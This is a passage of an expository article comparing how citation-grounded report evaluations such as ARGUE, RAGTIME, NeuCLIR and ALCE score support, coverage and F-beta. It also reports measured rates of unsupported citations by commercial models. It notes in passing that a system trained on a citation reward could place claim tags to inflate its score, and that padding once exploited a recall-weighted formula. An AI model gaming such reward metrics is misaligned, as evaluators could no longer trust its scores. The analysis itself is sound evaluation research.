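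Sentences that rightly have no citation can optionally earn credit. If the five such sentences in the film report count as successes, they must also be added back to the denominator, so precision is 10/10, still 1.0. The credit changes precision only when a report has errors. If the four uncited repeats count as errors, the credit raises precision from 5/9 = 0.56 to 10/14 = 0.71, just because the report has an introduction, a conclusion and some transitions. That is a weak reason for a better score, and the NeuCLIR track did not adopt the credit.

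Lawrie and colleagues computed an "ARGUE score" for NeuCLIR. A sentence that correctly gives a nugget and has support counts as 1, a sentence in any penalized category counts as 0, and neutral sentences are excluded. The score is ARGUE's original sentence precision with only one rewarded category. The film report would again score 5/5.

They also reported sentence support, the share of a report's sentences that the cited documents support, whether or not the sentences match a nugget. In RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues made sentence support the main precision measure. Auto-ARGUE computes it too, but Walden and colleagues call it "sentence precision", so that term refers to two different calculations in the ARGUE literature.

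The difference is the treatment of supported sentences that match no nugget. Let r be the number of rewarded sentences, n the number of supported sentences outside the nugget list, and p the number of penalized sentences. Then:

ARGUE's original precision = r ÷ (r + p)

sentence support = (r + n) ÷ (r + n + p)

If the judgments are the same, sentence support is never lower than the ARGUE score, because adding n to both the top and the bottom of a fraction moves it towards 1. In NeuCLIR, sentence support was higher for all 34 Chinese and Persian runs, though the size of the gap varied. Two Chinese runs from the University of Waterloo had almost the same ARGUE score, 0.348 and 0.346, but their sentence support was 0.594 and 0.399. The most likely explanation is that the first run had many more accurate sentences that no assessor had asked for.

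TREC published Auto-ARGUE's per-request scores for AMU1ML, a RAGTIME run, and they include an extreme case. For one request, the report had ten sentences, but two did not count because they had no citation and needed none. The cited documents supported six of the other eight, so sentence support was 6/8 = 0.75. The report covered none of the 20 nuggets. Under ARGUE's original formula, the six supported sentences would be neutral, leaving no rewards and two penalties, so precision would be 0/2 = 0.

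Whether 0.75 or 0 is the better score depends on what precision is for. If it is meant to measure whether a reader can trust the sentences, 0.75 is right, and recall already reflects that the report missed the point. A precision of 0 would penalize the report twice for the same failure. This is a good argument for sentence support, which keeps precision and recall more independent.

The original formula's second weakness is that it often depends on very few sentences. Only 39% of the sentences in RAGTIME mentioned a nugget, so a 12-sentence report would have about five that could earn a reward, and one more error would change its precision considerably. If a report has neither rewards nor penalties, precision is 0/0, which is undefined. In NeuCLIR, each of the nine Chinese runs with the highest ARGUE scores varied more across requests on that score than on sentence support. For the top run,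 the standard deviation was 0.263 for the ARGUE score and 0.136 for sentence support.

On the other hand, sentence support is easy to raise. A report with four rewarded and four penalized sentences scores 0.5 on both measures. Adding twelve accurate but useless sentences would raise its sentence support to 16/20 = 0.8 but leave its ARGUE precision at 0.5.

The definitions of sentence support also don't specify whether sentences without a citation count in the denominator. The phrase "the proportion of the report's sentences" suggests that every sentence counts, as in the 7/16 for the film report. In Auto-ARGUE's published scores, however, the denominator includes only sentences that have a citation or need one. The AMU1ML run had 872 sentences across all requests, of which 806 counted, and the cited documents supported 653. Its overall sentence support was therefore 653/806 = 0.81, but it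 would have been 0.75 with every sentence in the denominator.

| Measure | Counts as a success | Denominator | Film report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUE's worked example; NeuCLIR's ARGUE score | supported sentences that answer a nugget question | successes and penalized sentences | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| ARGUE's formula with the optional credit | the same, plus sentences that rightly have no citation | successes and penalized sentences | 10/10 = 1.0 |
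| Sentence support, as Auto-ARGUE computes it | all supported sentences with citations | sentences that have or need a citation | 7/7 = 1.0, or 7/11 = 0.64 if the repeats need citations |
| Sentence support over every sentence | all supported sentences with citations | all sentences | 7/16 = 0.44 |

Some newer evaluations include uncited text in their scores. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a study of how large the cited passages should be, computes its overall scores over every statement the model generates, including those without a citation. This avoids having to decide which statements need a citation, but introductions and transitions then count the same as factual claims.

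*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which evaluates machine-written research summaries, is more lenient toward sentences without their own citation. A sentence scores 1 if the sources cited in it, or in a few sentences before and after it, support all its claims. The description in the request also counts as a source for every sentence. Sentence 5 of the film report would probably pass, because sentence 6 cites an article on the planned re-release. Sentence 1 would pass because the reporter's request already calls the two films the highest-grossing. This method is closer to how people read a paragraph with one citation at its end, but it makes it harder to tell which source supports which claim.

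Runs with equally well-supported citations can also score differently depending on how uncited claims are treated. In the scores TREC released for another RAGTIME run, from one of the Johns Hopkins teams, Auto-ARGUE found that 94% of the citations supported their sentences. The run's reports also had 77 sentences that made a new claim without a citation. The 94% figure leaves these sentences out, but sentence support includes them in its denominator and was 0.87.

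### One false fact in a long sentence

A single verdict may have to cover several claims. Sentence 12 of the film report says that the re-release took place because of the pandemic, that the pandemic delayed other films, and that the delays gave *Avatar* its opportunity. The source might support only two of these claims.

NeuCLIR and RAGTIME had assessors record whether a document supported a sentence fully, partially or not at all, but RAGTIME counted only full support as success. Lawrie and colleagues explain that a judgment of partial support does not show which part of the sentence lacks support. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to questions about images, instead gives each sentence a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages the scores over the answer.

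The result then depends on how the writer divides the text into sentences. Suppose a report contains ten facts and a citation doesn't support one of them. The table shows the scores for the same ten facts in sentences of different lengths.

| Facts per sentence | Sentences | Full support only | Half credit for partial support | Share of single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
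| 2 | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Short sentences therefore raise the score without making the report any more accurate. Half credit reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. It also gives the same score to a sentence with one error in ten facts as to one with five errors in ten.

Average sentence length can differ greatly between systems. On RAGTIME's short requests, sentences averaged about 70 characters in the organizers' own run and about 190 in the runs of a team called GenAIus. A GenAIus sentence had room for nearly three times as much material, so there was more in it that could be unsupported. The sentence support scores alone don't show how much of the difference between two such teams comes from accuracy and how much from style.

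Because systems mark their own sentence boundaries, Mayfield and colleagues recommend that evaluations give participants guidelines for splitting text. In RAGTIME, the reports from one team, DFKI, averaged exactly one "sentence" of more than 10,000 characters with 50 citations. RAGTIME requires each cited document to support the sentence on its own, so such a report could pass only if every cited news article supported the entire text. This was probably a formatting problem, but a report that fails for this reason gets the same score as one in which every claim is false.

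Some sentences also can't be judged without context. Sentence 3 of the film report says that "this achievement" was announced in July 2019, and only sentence 2 identifies the achievement. NeuCLIR's assessors saw the sentences citing a given document as a group, without the surrounding text, and had to open the full report when they needed context.

### Claims and blocks as units

One remedy is to judge each claim separately. The best-known early metric of this kind is FActScore (2023), which splits a text into short statements of one fact each and reports the share that a reference source supports. Mayfield and colleagues mention it as a possible complement to an evaluation like theirs.

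Several recent evaluations work this way. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports from text and other media, uses this formula:

citation recall = claims that their cited references support ÷ all claims

A model trained to decide whether one text implies another gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether all the references for a claim, taken together, support it. This measure is the claim-level counterpart of sentence support. It is called "recall" because it counts how many claims have the support they should have, and it does not involve nuggets. The formula has no neutral category, so an introductory claim without a reference would lower the score.

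*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is closer to ARGUE's tree. It uses a citation score as part of the reward for training a research system. The system puts tags around each cited claim, and any text outside the tags counts as an uncited claim. A language model judges whether the citations support each cited claim and whether each uncited claim needs a citation. The final score is an average over all claims, so uncited claims stay in the denominator even when they need no citation, unlike in ARGUE. Here too the system decides where each claim begins and ends, and because the score is part of its training reward, it could learn to place tags wherever they raise the score most.

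TREC stayed with sentences because judging claims has two drawbacks. The first is the added labor. RAGTIME needed 25,032 judgments on whether a document supports a sentence, and if the average sentence had two or three claims, that number would have doubled or tripled. *Wyvern* and *DEEPRUBRIC* avoid this labor by using models as judges. The second is that the text must be divided into claims, a task much like the listing of facts that NIST's assessors had found unworkable. A program can do this, but another program may produce a different number of claims, and a claim cut from its sentence can lose a date or a name that it needs to be true.

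Other researchers have moved to units larger than the sentence. *RAVine* (2025), an evaluation of systems that search the web and write long reports, objects to methods that penalize every sentence without a citation, because a complete factual statement may run over several sentences. In the film report, for example, sentences 5 to 7 together describe one re-release, but only the last two have citations. *RAVine* instead divides the report into blocks. For each block, it compares the pages the system cited with the pages that the block's nuggets came from, and then averages the results over the blocks.

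Coverage and citation quality are thus measured in the same unit, which removes ARGUE's mismatch between nuggets and sentences. But the citation check is narrower because it depends on a list of expected pages. Citing a sound page that is not on the list would count against the report, and a block can contain a false sentence next to a well-chosen citation.

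## How citations earn or lose credit

In ARGUE, a citation can change both precision and recall. Mayfield and colleagues set three tests for a valid citation. The cited document must support the sentence, meaning that someone who reads the document can confirm what the sentence says. The sentence must also respond to the request by answering a nugget question that the document is listed under. The third test, which is optional, is whether a talented author in the field would have included the citation.

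Failing the first test penalizes the report, but failing only the second has no effect, since a supported sentence that answers no nugget question is neutral. TREC has not used the third test to score reports, though RAGTIME's assessors judged something similar when they graded documents for the track's search task. They gave the top grade to documents with information fit for a report's lead paragraph, which the guidelines called an "excellent citation for a report".

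One citation per sentence is usually enough, but an evaluator who wants to measure completeness can require every valid and important one. The model report on the two films cites seven documents for the year *Endgame* took the record, while a system's report needs to cite only one of them.

Support is a stricter condition than similarity. If a sentence dates the record to 2018 and the article dates it to 2019, a program that checks only for similar meaning might accept the sentence. Mayfield and colleagues consider it more accurate, but harder, to test whether the document entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is.

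### One citation and two scores

The film report has a precision of 5/5 and a recall of 3/5. Suppose its seventh sentence, on the scenes added after the end credits, mistakenly cited an article about the Chinese re-release. Precision would fall to 4/5 = 0.8, and recall would fall to 2/5 = 0.4 because no other sentence earns credit for the nugget on what the studio did to *Endgame*.

The same mistake in the tenth sentence, on *Avatar*'s takings in China, would lower the scores less. Precision would again be 0.8, but recall would stay at 0.6 because the next two sentences earn the same nugget. Repeating a fact with a different source therefore protects recall against a bad citation, but it uses space in a report with a length limit.

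Taking credit away from both precision and recall for a bad citation is reasonable if the scores are meant to reflect what a reader can verify. It makes diagnosis harder, because a system that finds the right facts but cites them badly gets the same coverage score as one that missed them. RAGTIME's assessors judged support and nugget matches separately, so a researcher can still tell the two failures apart in the data.

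### Several citations on one sentence

A report that combines sources will often have sentences that draw on two documents. Here is one made up from the film example, citing documents D13 and D4: "*Endgame* took the record in July 2019, and Marvel had added six minutes of footage to it." According to the nugget list, of these two facts D13 gives only the date and D4 gives only the footage, so each half of the sentence has a source.

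Under RAGTIME's rule, the sentence fails because each cited document must fully support it by itself, and neither does. The report loses precision and credit for both nuggets. If the system had written two short sentences with one citation each, both would have passed.

NeuCLIR allowed up to two citations per sentence, and its assessors graded each one separately. If two articles each supported a different part of a sentence, both citations would count as partial support. Assessors did not check whether the two together gave full support, because they judged sentences grouped by cited document. The sentence would have no full support on record, although a reader with both articles could confirm all of it. Lawrie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

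ALCE, the benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), instead joins the cited passages into one text, and a model trained to recognize entailment checks whether that text supports the sentence. D13 and D4 together support it, so the sentence passes. ALCE's "citation recall" is the share of sentences that pass, which is close to what RAGTIME calls sentence support.

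ALCE then tests whether each citation is needed. It marks a citation as irrelevant if both of these are true:

- the cited passage alone does not support the sentence
- the sentence's other citations support it without that passage

Neither D4 nor D13 supports the film sentence alone, but together they do, so both citations count.

This test can reject valid citations when sources overlap. Suppose the sentence also cites D12, which gives the July date too. The program removes one citation at a time, and the remaining two support the sentence whether it removes D12 or D13. It therefore marks both as irrelevant and credits only one of the three citations, even though removing both would leave the date without a source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this error. They had no model that could reliably recognize partial support, so their automatic citation precision scores were lower than human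 ones.

Human judges can avoid the error. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people grade each citation and decide whether a sentence's citations together supported it. They count a partially supporting citation as correct if the citations jointly support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone, so all three citations would count. They do this to avoid penalizing a system for combining information from several sources.

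*UNH @ Rag4Reports* describes programs that Tran, McCarthy and colleagues built to score RAGTIME reports. One of these programs uses a much simpler rule. For each sentence, it checks only the first citation that it can match to a document.

The table applies the five rules to the film sentence, to the same sentence with D12 added, and to a simpler sentence that says only that *Endgame* took the record in July 2019. The simpler sentence cites D13, which gives the month, and D2, which gives only the year.

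| Rule | Two facts, citing D13 and D4 | Two facts, citing D13, D4 and D12 | One fact, citing D13 and D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTIME: every document must support the whole sentence | fails | fails | fails |
| NeuCLIR: a separate grade for each document | partial, partial | not allowed | full, partial |
| ALCE: documents judged together, then each one for need | passes, 2/2 citations count | passes, 1/3 count | passes, 1/2 count |
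| Liu and colleagues: documents judged together, with credit for partial support | passes, 2/2 count | passes, 3/3 count | passes, 1/2 count |
| Tran and colleagues: first document only | fails | fails | passes |

The third sentence fails outright only under RAGTIME's rule, even though D13 fully supports it. Under that rule, an extra citation can never help a sentence and may make it fail. If each citation had an independent 80% chance of fully supporting its sentence, a sentence with one citation would pass 80% of the time and one with three would pass 51%.

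Many teams cited sparingly. In RAGTIME's short reports, four teams averaged almost exactly one citation per sentence. The CSU team averaged more than three, and its three runs had the lowest sentence support in the multilingual task. This is weak evidence about the rule, because CSU's reports also covered few nuggets and may have been poor overall. The coordinators' run averaged 1.7 citations per sentence and had the fifth-highest sentence support.

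The rule suits how RAGTIME divided the work. Assessors judged sentence-document pairs according to the languages they could read, and judging an Arabic article and a Chinese one together would have required someone who read both. The rule also means that a reader can open any one citation and find the whole sentence confirmed. But it penalizes sentences that combine sources, which is largely what reports are for.

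*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* makes a similar objection. It splits each sentence into subclaims and checks each subclaim against all the documents the sentence cites. The film sentence would score 2/2. If D4 did not mention the footage, it would score 1/2, while RAGTIME and ALCE would both score it 0.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide errors in how the claims are connected. Two documents may each support half of a sentence while neither supports the "because" that joins the halves, and that link can be lost when a program separates them. Such errors are common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that STORM, an earlier research system, had citation precision and recall of about 85%. Most of its remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections that the sources did not make, and few were invented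 sources.

### Missing citations and citations to nothing

ARGUE penalizes claims that need a citation but lack one, and it exempts introductions, summaries and repeated claims. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a generated statement may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

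Gao and colleagues also give a sentence without a citation a score of 0. Tran and colleagues' program instead divides the number of supported sentences by the number of cited sentences, so a report with one supported, cited sentence and 19 uncited ones would score a perfect 1.0.

It isn't always clear which sentences a citation covers. Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage to cover all of it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that allows for this habit when checking reports from web research systems. If a passage ends with a citation, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This avoids penalties that ARGUE might give those sentences, but it also checks the citation against sentences the writer may not have meant it to cover.

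A citation may also point to nothing, which on the open web means a dead or invented address. In a fixed collection, a program can easily detect the error by looking up the document's identifier. In RAGTIME's short reports, the team from Democritus University of Thrace cited an average of 3.00 different documents per report, of which only 1.85 were in the collection.

### Averaging by sentence or by citation

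Mayfield and colleagues offer two ways to combine the grades a judge gives to citations. Macro-averaging averages the grades within each sentence and then across sentences, so every sentence has equal weight. Micro-averaging averages all the grades together, so every citation has equal weight, which suits an evaluation focused on citation accuracy.

Suppose a report has two sentences. The first has one citation, which supports it. The second has four citations. One fully supports it, and the other three do not support it at all.

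| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average by citation | 2 good citations out of 5 | 0.40 |
| Average by sentence | (1/1 + 1/4) ÷ 2 | 0.625 |
| RAGTIME's sentence support | 1 sentence out of 2 | 0.50 |
| Sentences supported by their citations together | 2 sentences out of 2 | 1.00 |

Averaging by citation rewards a system for adding citations to the sentence that is easiest to support. If the first sentence had six good citations instead of one, the score by citation would rise from 2/5 to 7/10, while the score by sentence would not change. Mayfield and colleagues limit this by counting several citations for the same nugget in one sentence as a single citation.

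### Citation precision

NeuCLIR also reported "citation precision", the share of a report's citations that point to relevant documents, whether or not the report represents them accurately. A sentence that gives the wrong date can still raise this score if it cites an article on the right film.

Lawrie and colleagues computed the score with two definitions of a relevant document. One counted a document as relevant if it contained a nugget, and the other if assessors had marked it as relevant in the search task. The two definitions often gave different results for individual documents, and many nuggets appeared in "non-relevant" documents. But the runs' scores under the two definitions had a correlation of 0.9 in all three languages, so the choice matters little for comparing systems.

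High citation precision often went with low support. The Chinese run with the best citation precision, from the University of Amsterdam, scored 0.927, but the cited documents supported only 57% of its sentences. Another Amsterdam run scored 0.759 on citation precision and 0.269 on sentence support. These figures come from the overview's tables, but its text gives the best citation precision as only about 0.3.

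Others define citation precision differently. Gao and colleagues define it as the share of citations that are not irrelevant by the test above, on sentences that pass. For Liu and colleagues, it is the share of citations that support their sentence, with their allowance for partial support. Only NeuCLIR's version does not depend on what the sentence claims, so the three figures cannot be compared.

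### How often citations hold up

In the best-known early measurement, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four commercial answer engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) between February and March 2023. The queries ranged from Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences on average, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

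They also found that answers with more precise citations tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of -0.96. They attribute this to some engines copying or closely paraphrasing web pages, which produces well-supported text that may not answer the question. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. Citation recall was 98.7%, but the answer contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for an ordinary ChatGPT answer. High citation scores are therefore of little use without a measure of content.

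The 2023 figures are historical, since the engines have changed completely, but Tran and colleagues still cite them as evidence that evaluators can't take citation quality for granted. Later measurements disagree widely:

- *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for the research agents. In one of them, Perplexity's, the system's own sources left 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported.
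- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports the results of two other evaluations. In one, called FACT, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, called DRACO, the best system reached only 65% on citation quality over 100 tasks.
- In RAGTIME 2025, where most of the verdicts came from people, the best run had a sentence support of 0.643 under the strict rule for several citations.

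Onweller and colleagues, at the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on research questions in 2026. For each pair of sentence and citation, they checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. Among the 11 commercial models, between 81% and 96% of the citations were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts. Among the models with the most relevant citations, GPT-5.4 had the widest gap, with 94% on topic and 48% supporting the facts. NeuCLIR's runs show the same pattern of relevant documents and unsupported sentences.

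Models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed more tool calls. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit for two models from 2 calls to 150, and the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up their sources when they have too many to combine.

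Some of the low scores may come from the method. The program checks each citation separately, as RAGTIME does, so a sentence with two facts from two pages can fail twice. It also applies closing citations to earlier sentences, and the judge marks uncertain cases as unsupported. Newer models have also replaced the leading ones in the test. The figures from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because each evaluation used its own questions, units and definition of support.

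### Support is not truth

Liu and colleagues' annotators decided whether a citation supports a sentence by imagining the words "according to the cited webpages" in front of the sentence. Support therefore depends on the cited source, even if the source is wrong. Suppose a news article wrongly states that *Endgame* took the record in June 2019. If a report repeats the error and cites the article, its sentence is fully supported, but a report that gives the correct month from the model's memory, without a citation, gets a penalty.

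In practice, too, answers can be about equally correct but differ widely in how well their citations support them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used a program to attach the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% when the model read passages first. But the citations supported only 26.7% of the sentences written from memory, compared with 73.6% when the model read passages first.

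Mayfield and colleagues assume that the documents are truthful, as in most evaluations of search engines, and treat checking them as a separate problem outside ARGUE's scope. They want to measure whether the collection supports a report's statements. Measuring support also makes sense for readers, who cannot tell a true statement from an invented one without a source to check.

The assumption that the source documents are reliable may be false for the documents in use. RAGTIME's organizers took their news articles from a web crawl, filtered them by length and language, and sampled them by date. None of those steps checks reliability. A system gets the same credit for citing a dubious article as for citing a careful one, and a system that avoids doubtful sources may lose credit for a nugget found only in them. Readers are also worse off than the assessor, because the report usually states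 the claim as fact, without the "according to" that the support test adds.

Errors in the collection matter less for ranking systems than for interpreting a score. All the systems face the same errors, though a system that is good at spotting them gets no credit for it. But a sentence support of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the sentences are true.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* partly solves this problem by scoring factuality separately from citation. It checks each subclaim against all the documents relevant to the topic, whether or not the report cites them, so a correct claim with the wrong citation loses credit only on the citation score. But a claim still counts as factual if some document supports it, so a report that repeats a document's error and cites that document would earn credit on both scores. To catch such errors, assessors would have to grade the documents' reliability, but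 at NeuCLIR and RAGTIME they graded only relevance.

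## How the two scores become one

To rank systems that do well on one measure and badly on the other, an evaluation needs a rule that combines precision and recall. Mayfield and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. For RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues use a common one, F1, and report it alongside the two scores.

### F1 and F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which in RAGTIME are sentence support and nugget coverage:

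F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The harmonic mean lies between the two scores, closer to the lower one, and if either score is 0, so is F1. The AMU1ML report with a sentence support of 0.75 that covered none of its 20 nuggets therefore has an F1 of 0, whereas the ordinary average of its two scores would be 0.375.

In search, F1 has a concrete meaning because precision and recall share a numerator, the number of relevant articles returned. F1 is twice that number, divided by the number of articles returned plus the number of relevant articles in the archive. If a search returns 8 articles, 6 of them relevant, from an archive with 10 relevant articles, its F1 is 12/18 = 0.67. A report's sentence precision and nugget recall have different numerators, so its F1 is a convention that favors balanced reports, not a share of anything.

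Suppose two systems answer a request with 16 nuggets, the average number in RAGTIME's main task:

| | Supported sentences | Support | Nuggets covered | Coverage | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Report B | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two reports have nearly the same ordinary average, but B's F1 is much higher. F1 also responds most to the lower of the two scores. Covering one more nugget would raise A's F1 by 0.07, while fixing its only unsupported sentence would raise it by 0.01.

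F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general form, F-beta, has a parameter β that shifts the weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 favors recall, a β below 1 favors precision, and a β of 1 gives F1. The weights are easier to see in the reciprocal:

1/Fβ = (1/P + β²/R) ÷ (1 + β²)

In the combined score, recall has β² times the weight of precision, so recall's share of the total weight is 90% when β is 3 and 20% when β is 0.5.

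This form also shows the β at which the two reports tie. For A, 1/P is 1.11 and 1/R is 4.00. For B, they are 1.67 and 1.78. Lower is better, so A is ahead by 0.56 on 1/P and B is ahead by 2.22 on 1/R. Since β² multiplies 1/R, the reports tie when β² = 0.56/2.22 = 0.25, or β = 0.5.

| β | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.566 |

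The right β depends on how much an unsupported sentence harms the reader, so experiments on the reports alone can't determine it. Report B has eight unsupported sentences and report A has one. An analyst who opens every citation can strike out B's eight and still have nine nuggets. Someone who will paste the report into a briefing without checking it may prefer A, even though it has only four. Lin and Demner-Fushman note that any value of β fixes one particular tradeoff, and that applications may need very different ones.

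### When length stood in for precision

TREC's question answering track had to make the same choice in 2003, when it began scoring answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" Its formula measured precision without checking any sentence:

recall = vital nuggets found ÷ vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 characters × all nuggets found, vital or okay

precision = 1 if the answer fits within the allowance, and otherwise allowance ÷ length

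An answer's length doesn't include spaces. In the example from Voorhees's pilot, the assessor's list on Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital. One system's answer contained two vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The answer was about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1.

The assessors could not count the facts in an answer, so length was used as a substitute. Voorhees justified this by arguing that users would prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. For questions with countable answers, such as "List the names of chewing gums", TREC calculated precision as the number of correct, distinct answers divided by the number returned, as Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. TREC scored those questions with F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

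The substitute also suited the systems of the time. Almost all of them copied passages from news articles, according to Lin and Demner-Fushman, so an answer was more likely to be verbose than to contain invented facts. Language models write their own sentences, and a character count cannot distinguish a sound sentence from an invented one of the same length. When each sentence cites a document, an assessor can check the sentence against it.

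The track gave recall far more weight than precision, with a β of 5 in 2003. Voorhees called this value arbitrary but thought it reflected both the importance of content and the crudeness of length as a measure. The choice of β had a large effect on the ranking in her pilot with eight systems. System F came first with answers averaging 936 characters, and system G came fourth with answers averaging 165. When she recomputed the scores with smaller values of β, G moved to first. System B, which wrote the longest answers at 1,237 characters, dropped from sixth to last.

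### Padding and caution

Setting β to 5 came close to scoring by recall alone, which rewards padding because each extra sentence is another chance to match a nugget.

In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a baseline that the research company BBN submitted alongside its three official runs. The baseline took sentences that mentioned the question's subject from the top 1,000 search results, skipped those that mostly repeated words already in the answer, and stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters. The researchers chose this length because the formula favored recall. The baseline scored 0.49, higher than every run in the track except BBN's other three, which scored 0.520 to 0.555.

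Xu and colleagues suggest that either the systems of the time were immature or the formula was "fooled" by long answers. The arithmetic supports the second explanation. Suppose a 4,000-character answer contains eight nuggets, about the average number on a 2003 list, including every vital one. Its allowance is 800 characters, so its precision is only 0.2. It still scores 0.87 when β is 5, compared with 0.33 when β is 1. Perfect precision on every question would have raised the average score of BBN's best run from 0.555 to only 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797. TREC lowered β to 3 in 2004, after concluding that 5 favored recall too heavily.

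Precision alone has the opposite fault, because the safest report says little. Two RAGTIME runs on the long topics, where reports could have up to 10,000 characters, come close to the two extremes. Auto-ARGUE gave them these scores:

| Run | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pybm25, Democritus University of Thrace | 0.971 | 0.009 | 0.49 | 0.017 |
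| zetaalpha, University of Amsterdam | 0.074 | 0.579 | 0.33 | 0.120 |

Reports from the Thrace team averaged about six sentences and 1,065 characters, a tenth of what the limit allowed. With 16 nuggets per request, their coverage of 0.009 means about one nugget in every seven reports. The Amsterdam reports averaged 47 sentences and 8,182 characters. The Thrace run would rank among the best in the track on sentence support alone, and the Amsterdam run would on coverage alone. An ordinary average of the two scores would put Thrace's nearly empty reports ahead of Amsterdam's nearly unsupported ones, while F1 gives both a low score.

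Auto-ARGUE gave the Thrace run's reports on the short topics a sentence support of 0.971, but human assessors gave them 0.475, so part of the run's apparent caution came from lenient scoring. The Amsterdam coverage is also suspect, because a support of 0.074 over 47 sentences leaves only three or four supported sentences, which could hardly contain nine nuggets. Auto-ARGUE probably credited nuggets in sentences that failed its support check. Under human scoring, such nuggets earn nothing, so padding a report with unsupported sentences only lowers its precision.

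Padding a report with supported sentences raises its sentence support but does little for F1. Ten accurate, well-cited sentences that matched no nugget would raise Report A's F1 only from 0.391 to 0.396, though the gain would be larger if a few of them matched nuggets. Sentence support has no length penalty, unlike TREC's old formula, which penalized every character beyond the allowance.

### Length limits and nugget density

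The simplest remedy is the length limit that Mayfield and colleagues recommend. RAGTIME set limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters for the same requests, and the organizers truncated longer reports before scoring them. Because the limits count characters instead of sentences, a system cannot get more room by writing longer sentences.

Extra space can change a report's Auto-ARGUE scores considerably. With five times the space, a run from the IDA Center for Computing Sciences raised its coverage from 0.365 to 0.604, while its support fell from 0.646 to 0.563. Its F1 still rose from 0.413 to 0.564. A GenAIus run improved on both measures, with coverage rising from 0.478 to 0.644 and support from 0.653 to 0.758. Longer reports therefore don't have to be less well supported, but coverage scores are comparable only between reports written to the same length limit.

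A limit does nothing about waste below it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, also report nugget density:

nugget density = nuggets covered ÷ sentences in the report

Report A has a density of 4/10 = 0.40 and Report B has 9/20 = 0.45, so B's extra sentences, though poorly supported, contributed at least as many nuggets per sentence as A's. The Amsterdam run has a density of about 0.2, or one nugget for every five sentences.

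Dietz and colleagues used density to study Crucible, a system that writes reports of up to 2,000, 10,000 or 1,000,000 characters. At the highest setting, length is effectively unlimited, so density is the main check on it. Removing sentences that covered none of the nuggets Crucible had predicted for the topic raised density by 11%, 33% and 140% in their comparisons, but generally lowered nugget recall. The filter used Auto-ARGUE's own prompts, so some of the gain may have come from matching the judge.

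Density can exceed 1 because a sentence can contain several nuggets. A system can therefore raise its density by joining two sentences with "and". The combined sentence is less likely to pass the support check, so the two measures partly limit each other. Dietz and colleagues also report the share of sentences that contain at least one nugget, which gives no extra credit for several nuggets in one sentence.

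### Averaging over topics

A run has one pair of scores for each topic, and there are two ways to turn them into a single F1. One is to compute F1 for each topic and average the results. The other is to average precision and recall over the topics and compute F1 from the two averages. Suppose a run does this on two topics:

| | Support | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
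| Topic 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two topics' F1 scores average 0.30, but the F1 computed from the topics' average scores, 0.60 and 0.40, is 0.48. The second calculation lets good support on one topic make up for poor support on the other, although neither report had both decent support and decent coverage.

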